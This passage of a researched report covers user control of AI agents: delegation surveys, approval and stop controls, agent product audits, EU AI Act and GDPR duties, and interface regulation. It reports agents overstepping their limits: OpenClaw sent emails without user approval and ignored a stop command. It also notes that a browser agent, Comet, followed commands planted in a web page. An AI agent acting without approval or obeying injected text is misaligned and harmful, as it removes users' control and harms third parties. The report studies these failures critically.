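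A single control for how much to delegate can't express wishes like these, but the survey gives only modest evidence that they are common. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to do the task itself, and 25.6% included both. Only 8.8% included an explicit wish to keep the right to review, approve or override. Some of the other respondents may have taken that right for granted, since they weren't asked about it. The question went only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement, so the answers leave out those who would refuse it altogether.

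### What workers want from agents

Workers' wishes matter for a different reason, because someone else often chooses their software. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks from their own jobs. Before rating a task, workers considered whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job. They still favored automation, on average, for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

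Workers' enthusiasm for automation depended on the type of work. In arts, design and media, they favored automating only 17.1% of tasks. Several were happy for AI to take over the tedious parts of their workflow but objected to letting it create the content.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers and 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needed, on a scale from H1 (the agent does everything) to H5 (the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement). Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. An equal partnership, H3, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

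Shao and colleagues present this as a gap between the human involvement workers want and the involvement experts think necessary. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what works. A worker may choose H4 because she wants to stay involved or because she thinks the agent would fail without her. In the second case, a better agent would change her answer. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues has the same problem, since it measured "desired" collaboration by asking how much would be needed.

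The ratings date from the first half of 2025, so the experts were judging agents much weaker than those of late 2026. Shao and colleagues also averaged the workers' ratings for each task, which hides any disagreement between people who do the same job.

### Regretting an email

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science students used a real agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent of this kind. After each task, they answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

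| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students objected to this in their comments, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had checked before acting. A milder form appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder.

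One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused first, in case there was something to add or leave out. It is hard to call the email unauthorized, but a person who says "send it" before a draft exists has not approved the wording. Developers should therefore treat an instruction to send and approval of the finished message as separate permissions, at least for messages to other people.

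Pochampally and colleagues think the email was different because it was irreversible and visible to someone else. They point out that the assignment task had higher stakes but produced no similar demand for approval. That comparison is not quite fair, because in the assignment task the agent only identified a file and submitted nothing. It may simply show that people mind an agent's actions more than its advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways.

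The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30, so disappointing emails may explain some of the lower trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the researchers asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which was bound to produce complaints. Even so, the gap between 4.65 and the other four figures is too large to dismiss, especially as the students knew that the email went to a test account.

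### What people say and what they do

Surveys can show which distinctions people draw and what they would object to. They are a much weaker guide to what people will do with a working agent, because an imaginary agent makes no mistakes and takes no effort to set up.

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted less automation for workplace tasks than for travel, but they would pay more for it. The median was $8.99 a month for a workplace service and $3 for a travel service. This suggests that who appears to want more delegation depends on whether people are asked how much automation they want or how much they would pay for it.

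Shao and colleagues compared what the workers in their study wanted with how people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, around the end of 2024. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's use. This doesn't prove that those workers were insincere, because some of the occupations may employ few people, or their workers may not have known what Claude could do.

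People may also want a safeguard but fail to use it. The students gave an average rating of 4.60 out of 5 to the statement that they would prefer to approve important actions. But when Anthropic's hired testers were shown approval prompts, they refused few of the dangerous commands.

How much people delegate is also an unreliable guide to how much they want to delegate. A user who accepts every suggestion may be tired, and one who never delegates may not have found the setting. In *Delegating to Software Agents*, Milewski and Lewis (1997) offered another explanation for why people keep tasks to themselves, drawing on research about managers, who often avoid delegating even to capable staff. Delegation takes effort because the person has to explain the task, check the result and trust somebody else with it.

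A simple formula shows how much this effort can matter. Suppose a task takes d minutes by hand, e minutes to explain once, and c minutes to check each time. Delegating it n times saves:

n × (d − c) − e minutes

If a task takes 5 minutes by hand, 30 to explain once and 2 to check each time, the user breaks even the tenth time she delegates it. For a monthly task, that takes ten months, so she could sensibly refuse to delegate it even to an agent she trusts completely. If checking takes as long as doing the work, delegation never saves time.

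### Agents that learn what kind of help to give

An agent can't simply ask people what they want, because many don't know. In Schiaffino and Amandi's survey, 40% of participants could not name any situation in which they would clearly prefer one kind of help to another. Most of these people had limited experience with agents.

Schiaffino and Amandi (2006) built agents that learn how much each user wants to delegate. Their paper, *Polite Personal Agents*, gives the example of John Smith, who is scheduling a meeting for a Saturday. His agent has information that one participant never attends meetings on Saturdays. It can warn him, suggest another date, act on his behalf, or do nothing.

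Under the confidence rule that Kozierok and Maes used, an agent that is sure of a better date suggests it or makes the change. Schiaffino and Amandi object that an agent can be sure of the right date without being sure that Smith wants to hear it. He may prefer to be warned and choose the date himself. In *Personalizing user–agent interaction* (2006), they also object that the confidence thresholds are fixed and the same for every action. That isn't true of Kozierok and Maes's scheduling agent, whose users could set thresholds for each kind of action, but those users still couldn't ask for a warning instead of a suggestion.

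Schiaffino and Amandi's method, called WATSON (for "warning, action, suggestion or nothing"), works as follows:

1. The agent records each occasion on which it helps: the situation, the kind of help, whether it interrupted, what the user was doing, and how the user reacted.
2. It searches the record for rules, such as "when it quietly notified Smith of a problem with an office meeting, he told it to interrupt next time". A rule's support is the share of all recorded occasions that fit it.
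3. It looks for similar rules that agree or conflict with this one, and calculates a certainty.
4. If the certainty is above 0.2, the rule enters the user's profile, and the agent follows it in future. In situations the profile doesn't cover, the agent goes back to using its confidence.

The certainty is:

0.7 × support of the rule + 0.15 × share of the evidence that agrees − 0.15 × share that conflicts

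In their example, the rule about office meetings has a support of 0.6 and all the other evidence agrees with it. The certainty is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.15 × 0 = 0.57, so the agent starts interrupting Smith in this situation.

The limit of 0.2 is low. A rule with a support of 0.1 and no conflicting evidence reaches 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.22, so three supporting occasions in a record of 30 would be enough. That may be acceptable for choosing between a warning and a suggestion, but it is weak evidence for letting an agent act alone.

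To test the method, the researchers interviewed 12 people about their preferences and built 39 sets of calendar data from the answers. WATSON chose the right kind of help 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the confidence-based method. The difference was clearest when a user wanted only a warning about a frequent problem, because the confidence-based agent kept offering solutions. The data came from what people said they wanted, so the test shows that the method can recover stated preferences but not that people were happier with the agent.

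Schiaffino and Amandi tested an earlier version, which could only warn, suggest or stay silent, with 30 real users of a calendar program. Half had an agent that used the method, and half had an agent without it. The agent that learned gave the expected kind of help more often, and it improved over time. The researchers published only the average for each session, so it is unclear whether the method worked for everyone or mainly for a few people with regular habits.

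### Three ways to control the heating

Heating is a good test of delegation because people feel the result. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) installed thermostats in 30 UK households for four weeks in early 2015. The price of energy in the study changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence. Each household started with £100 and kept whatever it didn't spend on heating.

The researchers built three designs and gave each one to ten households:

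- With the manual thermostat, people used four sliders to set the temperature they wanted at different prices. The thermostat then followed this rule.
- The direct learning thermostat worked out the rule from people's adjustments. When someone pressed "+", it updated its estimate of their preferences and heated to the temperature that the estimate recommended. It could take several presses to move the temperature by half a degree.
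- The indirect learning thermostat also learned from each adjustment, but it first heated to the temperature the person had asked for. After an hour it returned to the learned setting.

All three designs adjusted the heating without asking. They differed in who made the rule and in how the system used an instruction. The direct design treated a button press as evidence about the user, while the indirect design treated it as a temporary command. Every version also had a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour without the system learning from it. People could therefore make an exception, for example when somebody had a cold, without changing the rule.

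Alan and colleagues found that people formed different understandings and expectations of the thermostat, and used it in various ways to respond to prices while staying comfortable. They did not rank the designs by energy use or temperature, because the weather and each house's insulation also affected both. The study therefore doesn't show which design gave people the most suitable amount of control.

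The group's earlier Tariff Agent chose electricity tariffs and offered three levels of autonomy, which users could switch between at any time. In a six-week trial with 12 people, users took responsibility for bad outcomes when they could adjust the level. Shneiderman had worried that agents would blur responsibility, but this small trial suggests that letting people change how much they delegate can help keep it clear.

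### When the agent or the default chooses

An agent that infers how much its user wants to delegate may take that decision away from the user. Suppose Smith accepts several new meeting dates that the agent suggests, and the agent then begins to move meetings without asking. His behavior may well predict that he would agree, but if he didn't know that each approval counted towards giving the agent more authority, he never decided to give it that authority.

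The best reply is that people delegate this way all the time. A human assistant gradually learns to book rooms without asking, even though nobody states a rule. This works because the boss sees the bookings and can object, and because a sensible assistant doesn't take silence about rooms as permission to make larger decisions, such as firing someone. It is equally reasonable for an agent to infer permission for small, visible and reversible actions.

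For anything more serious, the agent can use what it has learned to propose a rule, such as "You accepted my last 20 changes to internal meetings. Should I make these myself?" The user then decides, but doesn't have to think of the rule herself. Fewer safeguards are needed when the agent infers that she wants to delegate less. If she starts rejecting its work, it can ask her more often without getting approval for the change, as long as it tells her, so that she doesn't keep relying on it for something it has stopped doing.

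Users can also check an inference before the agent relies on it. In interviews for *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), researchers described situations to people who were designing an agent to represent them. In one, the electricity grid operator asks every connected home to turn its heating down by two degrees for six hours, and the agent must decide whether to agree. The interviewers showed people the agent's answer next to their own and asked if they wanted to change the agent's description. The researchers warn in their title that participation may drive overtrust. Someone who helped describe an agent may assume it will represent her well in situations she never tested.

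If two in five people can't say what kind of help they want, most of them will end up with the developer's default. After Claude Code changed its default, for example, only users who knew they wanted manual approval were likely to look for it. Detailed settings may not change this. Pochampally and colleagues recommend permissions for each type of action, but caution that users who face too many options may settle for settings that are too permissive or too restrictive.

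Any default will suit some users better than others, but users notice more easily when an agent asks for approval too often than when it asks too rarely. They see every unwanted question and have a reason to look for the setting, whereas they may discover that the agent asks too rarely only after something has gone wrong. This is a good reason for agents to ask by default before actions that are hard to reverse, but not before every action.

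### When users disagree

Respecting users' wishes is harder when several people share a machine. In the heating study, 29 of the 30 participants listed other people in the home, but the learning thermostats built a single model of preferences. The algorithm treated individual adjustments as noisy evidence, so if one adult kept pressing "+" and another "−", it would probably have settled on a temperature that neither had chosen.

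It makes sense to let the most cautious person set the limit when an action can't be undone or exposes someone's private affairs. If one partner wants an agent to read the couple's shared mailbox and the other doesn't, the agent shouldn't read it. But this rule gives every member of the household a veto, which would be unreasonable for a thermostat. For small, reversible matters, it is fairer to let anyone override the setting for a limited time (an hour in the indirect design) and to show everyone who changed it.

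Another method is to give more weight to important people's wishes, as Kozierok and Maes's scheduling agents did. This settles disagreements quickly, but it tends to favor professors over students. An agent that uses such weights should at least show them to the people whose wishes it overrides.

An employer has more power than a worker. Shao and colleagues compared workers with AI experts rather than employers, so their figures don't show how often workers and employers disagree, but they do suggest what the disagreements would be about. Workers were less willing to automate tasks they enjoyed and tasks whose loss might put them out of work, and an employer may not give either reason much weight.

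An employer has good grounds to limit an agent more tightly than a worker would like, for instance by forbidding it to access customer records, but weaker grounds to force a worker to delegate more than she thinks safe. If she has to answer for a report, she needs the time and the right to check it before it goes out. An employer that removes her check should take responsibility for the mistakes she would have caught. This leaves open what employers owe to people who simply like doing the work, which is a question more about job quality than about control of an agent.

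### Approval that users cannot waive

Some users would switch off every approval prompt, but a developer could keep the prompts on for certain actions, such as large payments, permanent deletions and messages to strangers. One argument for this is the example of the student who wanted a check on an email they had requested. People give permission before they know exactly what the agent will do, and may notice a problem only when they see the finished action.

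Harm to others is a better reason to require a prompt than harm to the user. A user who wants to go without prompts can accept the risk of losing her own files, but she can't accept a loss on behalf of someone her agent removes from a waitlist.

There are good objections to compulsory confirmation prompts. Adults are entitled to take risks with their own property, and some people delegate because they find the task difficult or exhausting. Prompts also protect nobody if users approve them without reading them. An expert who has tested an agent on disposable data would gain nothing from confirming each deletion.

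These objections are strongest where the loss would fall only on the user. In those cases, she should be able to waive approval for one kind of action at a time, after seeing an example of what the agent could then do. Where other people could suffer an irreversible loss, the developer should keep some protection in place whatever the user prefers. Instead of a prompt, the developer can use a spending cap, a recycle bin or a short delay before sending, which can protect people without requiring anyone's constant attention. If OpenClaw had shown the students their finished email and waited a minute before sending it, those who wanted to check the wording could have done so, and the rest could have carried on with something else.

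## What guidelines, products and laws require

Guidelines commonly recommend explanations and ways to stop an agent, and products fairly often provide them. European Union law will require both for some high-risk uses, mostly from December 2027. Companies that make agents still decide almost entirely for themselves whether to support gradual handover and respect people's different wishes about delegation.

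### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published 18 design guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. The group included Horvitz, who had built LookOut 20 years earlier.

The team collected more than 150 recommendations from research papers, articles and product teams, merged overlapping ones, and tried the resulting guidelines on existing products. Then 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines on 20 popular products, including navigation apps, voice assistants and music recommenders. They looked for places where a product followed or broke each guideline, and pointed out wording they found unclear. Outside experts then reviewed the revised wording.

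This process shows that designers can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product. It doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes with products that follow them, which is the kind of evidence Shneiderman asked for in 1997.

| Principle | Closest of the 18 guidelines | What an agent would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Make clear why the system did what it did | Reasons before a costly action, not only afterwards |
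| Pausing and resuming | Make it easy to dismiss the system and to correct it | A way to halt halfway, save the task and continue |
| Authority by steps | Limit disruptive changes as the system adapts; do less when unsure of the user's goal | A rule for when the agent may do more without asking |
| Different wishes about delegation | Let users customize what the system monitors and how it behaves; learn from their behavior | Separate permissions for separate kinds of action |

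Most of the 20 products recommended, predicted or answered something, and a user could ignore a bad result, for example by skipping a song. But if an AI travel agent has already paid for a flight, dismissing the agent doesn't cancel the ticket.

The guideline on consequences has the same limitation. It covers showing users how their own actions will affect the system's later behavior, for instance that hiding one post will reduce similar posts. But an agent also has to show users the consequences of its own actions before it takes them. None of the 18 guidelines specifically covers approval before an irreversible step or a limit on which accounts the system can use.

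### Advice from a national laboratory

More recent advice deals directly with agents. Cohoon (2026), who studies users at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, published a short guide in August. It is a blog post and has no formal standing. It divides control into three stages:

- While the user is planning, the system should help them describe the task fully and foresee what will happen. A coding agent can show the exact lines it would change before the user accepts them.
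- While the agent is working, the user needs an easy way to stop it or undo what it did. Cohoon takes this from a 1990 paper by Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen, which told designers to provide "clearly marked exits".
- Once the agent has finished, it should present the result in the form that is easiest to judge. An agent that analyzed some data could plot it, and one that summarized research could add quotations and links.

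The third stage is a useful addition to Microsoft's list, because a user can't correct a mistake hidden in a long report. Cohoon also recommends sliders and similar settings that let users constrain a system, which partly covers the fourth principle. She gives no advice on when an agent should gain authority.

Her guide draws on interviews with researchers and technologists, some of whom were tired of rewriting their requests. One said it sometimes felt easier to do the work directly than to keep reviewing and going back and forth. Extra checks on small tasks would add to that effort.

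### What 30 products document

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the documented controls of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, they chose agents that could carry out varied tasks with little supervision, were open to the public, and required no software engineering skills. Each agent also had to be widely searched for or come from a prominent or highly valued developer.

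The researchers then filled in 45 fields of information about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. A second person reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied and only four made substantial comments. Where they could, the researchers opened accounts to look at the interfaces, but they didn't test how the agents behaved.

Of the 30 agents reviewed, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, customers' only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

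The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information, so that entry doesn't prove that a control is missing. It uses "None" only when they confirmed that a feature was absent. A documented stop button may still fail when someone presses it. Because the Index counts pausing and stopping together, it doesn't show how many of the 20 agents save the task so the user can resume it.

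Only five agents had a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen. Ten showed their written reasoning and a detailed record of their actions, which helps users check what the agent did. Six summarized their reasoning but gave no detailed record.

Staufer and colleagues put the five browser agents, which click and type on web pages for their users, in the top two of the five autonomy levels, where the user is an approver or an observer. Users of two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout.

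Giving users so few chances to step in is risky with browser agents, which can make purchases on live websites and read pages written by strangers. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text planted in a malicious web page as a command. A user who notices an agent following such a command can't stop it without a way to interrupt it.

People who set up business agents could choose triggers, permissions and approval steps in detail, but the finished agent might then start with nobody present, whenever an email arrived or a database changed. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default, but agents that started automatically could run without it. Users control such agents mostly through limits set in advance.

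The Index describes products as they were on December 31, 2025, and some have changed since. Claude Code, for example, moved to automated approval in August 2026. A company can remove an approval step from its default settings as easily as it added it, so users who want a control to stay need a contract or a law that requires it.

### Three duties in European law

The most relevant duties in EU law are in two articles of the AI Act and one of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In the AI Act, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it.

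| Provision | Who has the duty | What it gives people | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing a system can understand, override and stop it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III | A person can get an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them | August 2, 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2, 2027 |
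| GDPR, Article 22 | Organizations that decide how personal data is used | A person can refuse certain fully automated decisions or have a human review them | Since May 25, 2018 |

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. These include a company's use of an agent to rank job applicants and send rejections. An agent that sorts a private person's mail or books a holiday would not normally fall under any of these areas, so Article 14 doesn't cover most everyday agents.

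#### Stopping and overriding a system

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The recruiters must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its rankings correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a "safe state".

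Requiring a system to stop in a safe state is stricter than requiring a stop button. For example, the agent should halt between rejection emails and show the recruiters which ones it has sent. But Article 14 doesn't cover resuming, so a system could comply and still lose all its work.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. It is uncertain whether this awareness helps. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, although humans don't always judge an AI system's decisions well. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

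These duties were to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing from November, notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are finished.

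Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The company could therefore keep using an older recruitment agent without the controls in Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the systems' design does not change.

The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that define which kinds of system an assessment body may examine, but the list sets no rules for how an agent should behave.

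#### Explaining a decision

An applicant may be able to get an explanation of a decision, but she has no right to press the recruiters' stop button. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, or where the law makes an exception.

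Unlike an agent's explanation of a suggestion to its user, this explanation comes from the company after the decision and goes to someone who may never have seen the system. It could describe the company's procedure accurately without telling an applicant which words in her application lowered her ranking. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That is a good test, since an applicant can do little with an explanation that gives her nothing to dispute.

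The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear than the date for Article 14. The July amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and so has applied since August 2, 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant who asked for an explanation today would therefore probably struggle to rely on it.

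The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Someone who used an agent to choose a tenant for a spare room would not owe the rejected applicants an explanation under this article if the use counted as personal, though other laws might still apply.

#### Refusing an automated decision

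Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

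If the recruitment agent rejects people by itself, an applicant can therefore use Article 22 without waiting for the AI Act. But Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could have an employee approve every rejection and argue that a human made the decision. This approval doesn't help the applicant if the employee gives it without reading the rejection.

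The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks could begin only once the European Parliament had its own position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

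#### What these laws leave out

None of the three provisions requires gradual handover. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider that gave the recruitment agent more autonomy might have to strengthen the controls. But the provider could also release it with wide authority on the first day, as long as suitable controls were in place. The article doesn't require the agent to have a good record with that particular company.

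The provisions also do little to accommodate people's different wishes about delegation. Article 14 lets the overseer decide not to use the system in a particular case, but an employer can still tell a recruiter to use it routinely. Under Article 22, one applicant might consent to an automated decision while another insists on a human, but this choice covers only decisions that others make about them. It doesn't help a user who wants her own agent to file newsletters and leave her letters alone.

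### Regulating the interface

A law could also require specific controls in every agent, whatever its use. Feng and colleagues proposed this in December 2025, in their study of the interfaces of 22 agent systems. They identified six features that regulators could require:

- The user can follow the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over from it.
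- On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent works only while the user watches, and it collects less information.
- The user can set rules for how the agent acts and when it must ask for approval.
- The user can read, correct and delete what the agent remembers about them.
- An agent with deep access to a computer works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, and the interface shows whether the isolation is holding.

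The first four features on the list give legal form to parts of the principles on explanation, pausing and individual wishes. The fifth would be particularly useful with an agent that infers how much its user wants to delegate. If the agent had concluded that she is happy for it to move meetings without asking, she could find and delete that conclusion. No feature on the list covers giving an agent authority in steps, although a user could use the rules to do so herself.

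#### The case for it

Users can see an interface, but most can't see the safeguards inside a model or its supporting software. Requiring a control in the interface also forces the company to build whatever that control needs to work. For example, a company can't offer a working takeover button unless its agent can hand over a task partway through.

Rules about interface design have precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and accessibility laws require interfaces that people with visual and motor impairments can use. Many agent companies already offer some of the six features because customers like them. Feng and colleagues still want rules requiring the features, so that a company can't drop one because it is inconvenient or because an experiment on users shows that removing it is better for business.

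#### A control can be present and useless

The main objection is that a company could provide every required control and leave its users no safer. Feng and colleagues raise several versions of this themselves. A user in watch mode may look at the screen while thinking about something else. The reasoning an agent displays may not be its real reasoning. An agent might word its requests in a way that nudges people to approve them. A setting that lets users edit the agent's memory helps little if it takes ten clicks to find.

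The incidents and experiments of the past year support the objection. Summer Yue's messages didn't trigger OpenClaw's stop command, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Both systems would have satisfied a law that only required a stop command and an approval prompt.

Cookie banners are a discouraging precedent for legally required approval prompts, which could become just as routine. Feng and colleagues cite privacy consent screens as an example of interface regulation, but they also warn about designs that steer people towards choices they didn't intend. The EU's Council now wants to allow more kinds of cookie without consent, partly to reduce the number of banners, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

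Feng and colleagues recommend testing how a rule affects users and preparing independent evaluators to check that a feature works as intended. Both should be conditions of the proposal. An evaluator could press pause at random moments and count how many more actions the agent takes. To test an approval prompt, an evaluator could insert harmful actions and measure how many users refuse them, as Anthropic did. A company would then have to show that its users can exercise the control, and could choose the design that best lets them do so.

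They are less convincing when they suggest regulating first the features that companies have the least reason to build voluntarily, such as sandbox health. This is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary rules, but they also say that nobody yet knows the best way to measure sandbox health, and that a poor measure could make a broken sandbox look safe. A regulator would do better to start with rules about stopping the machine, because the result is easy to test.

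Even a well-tested interface can't keep users in control when nobody is looking at it. So for business agents that start by themselves, a law would have to require limits set in advance, such as a cap on spending.
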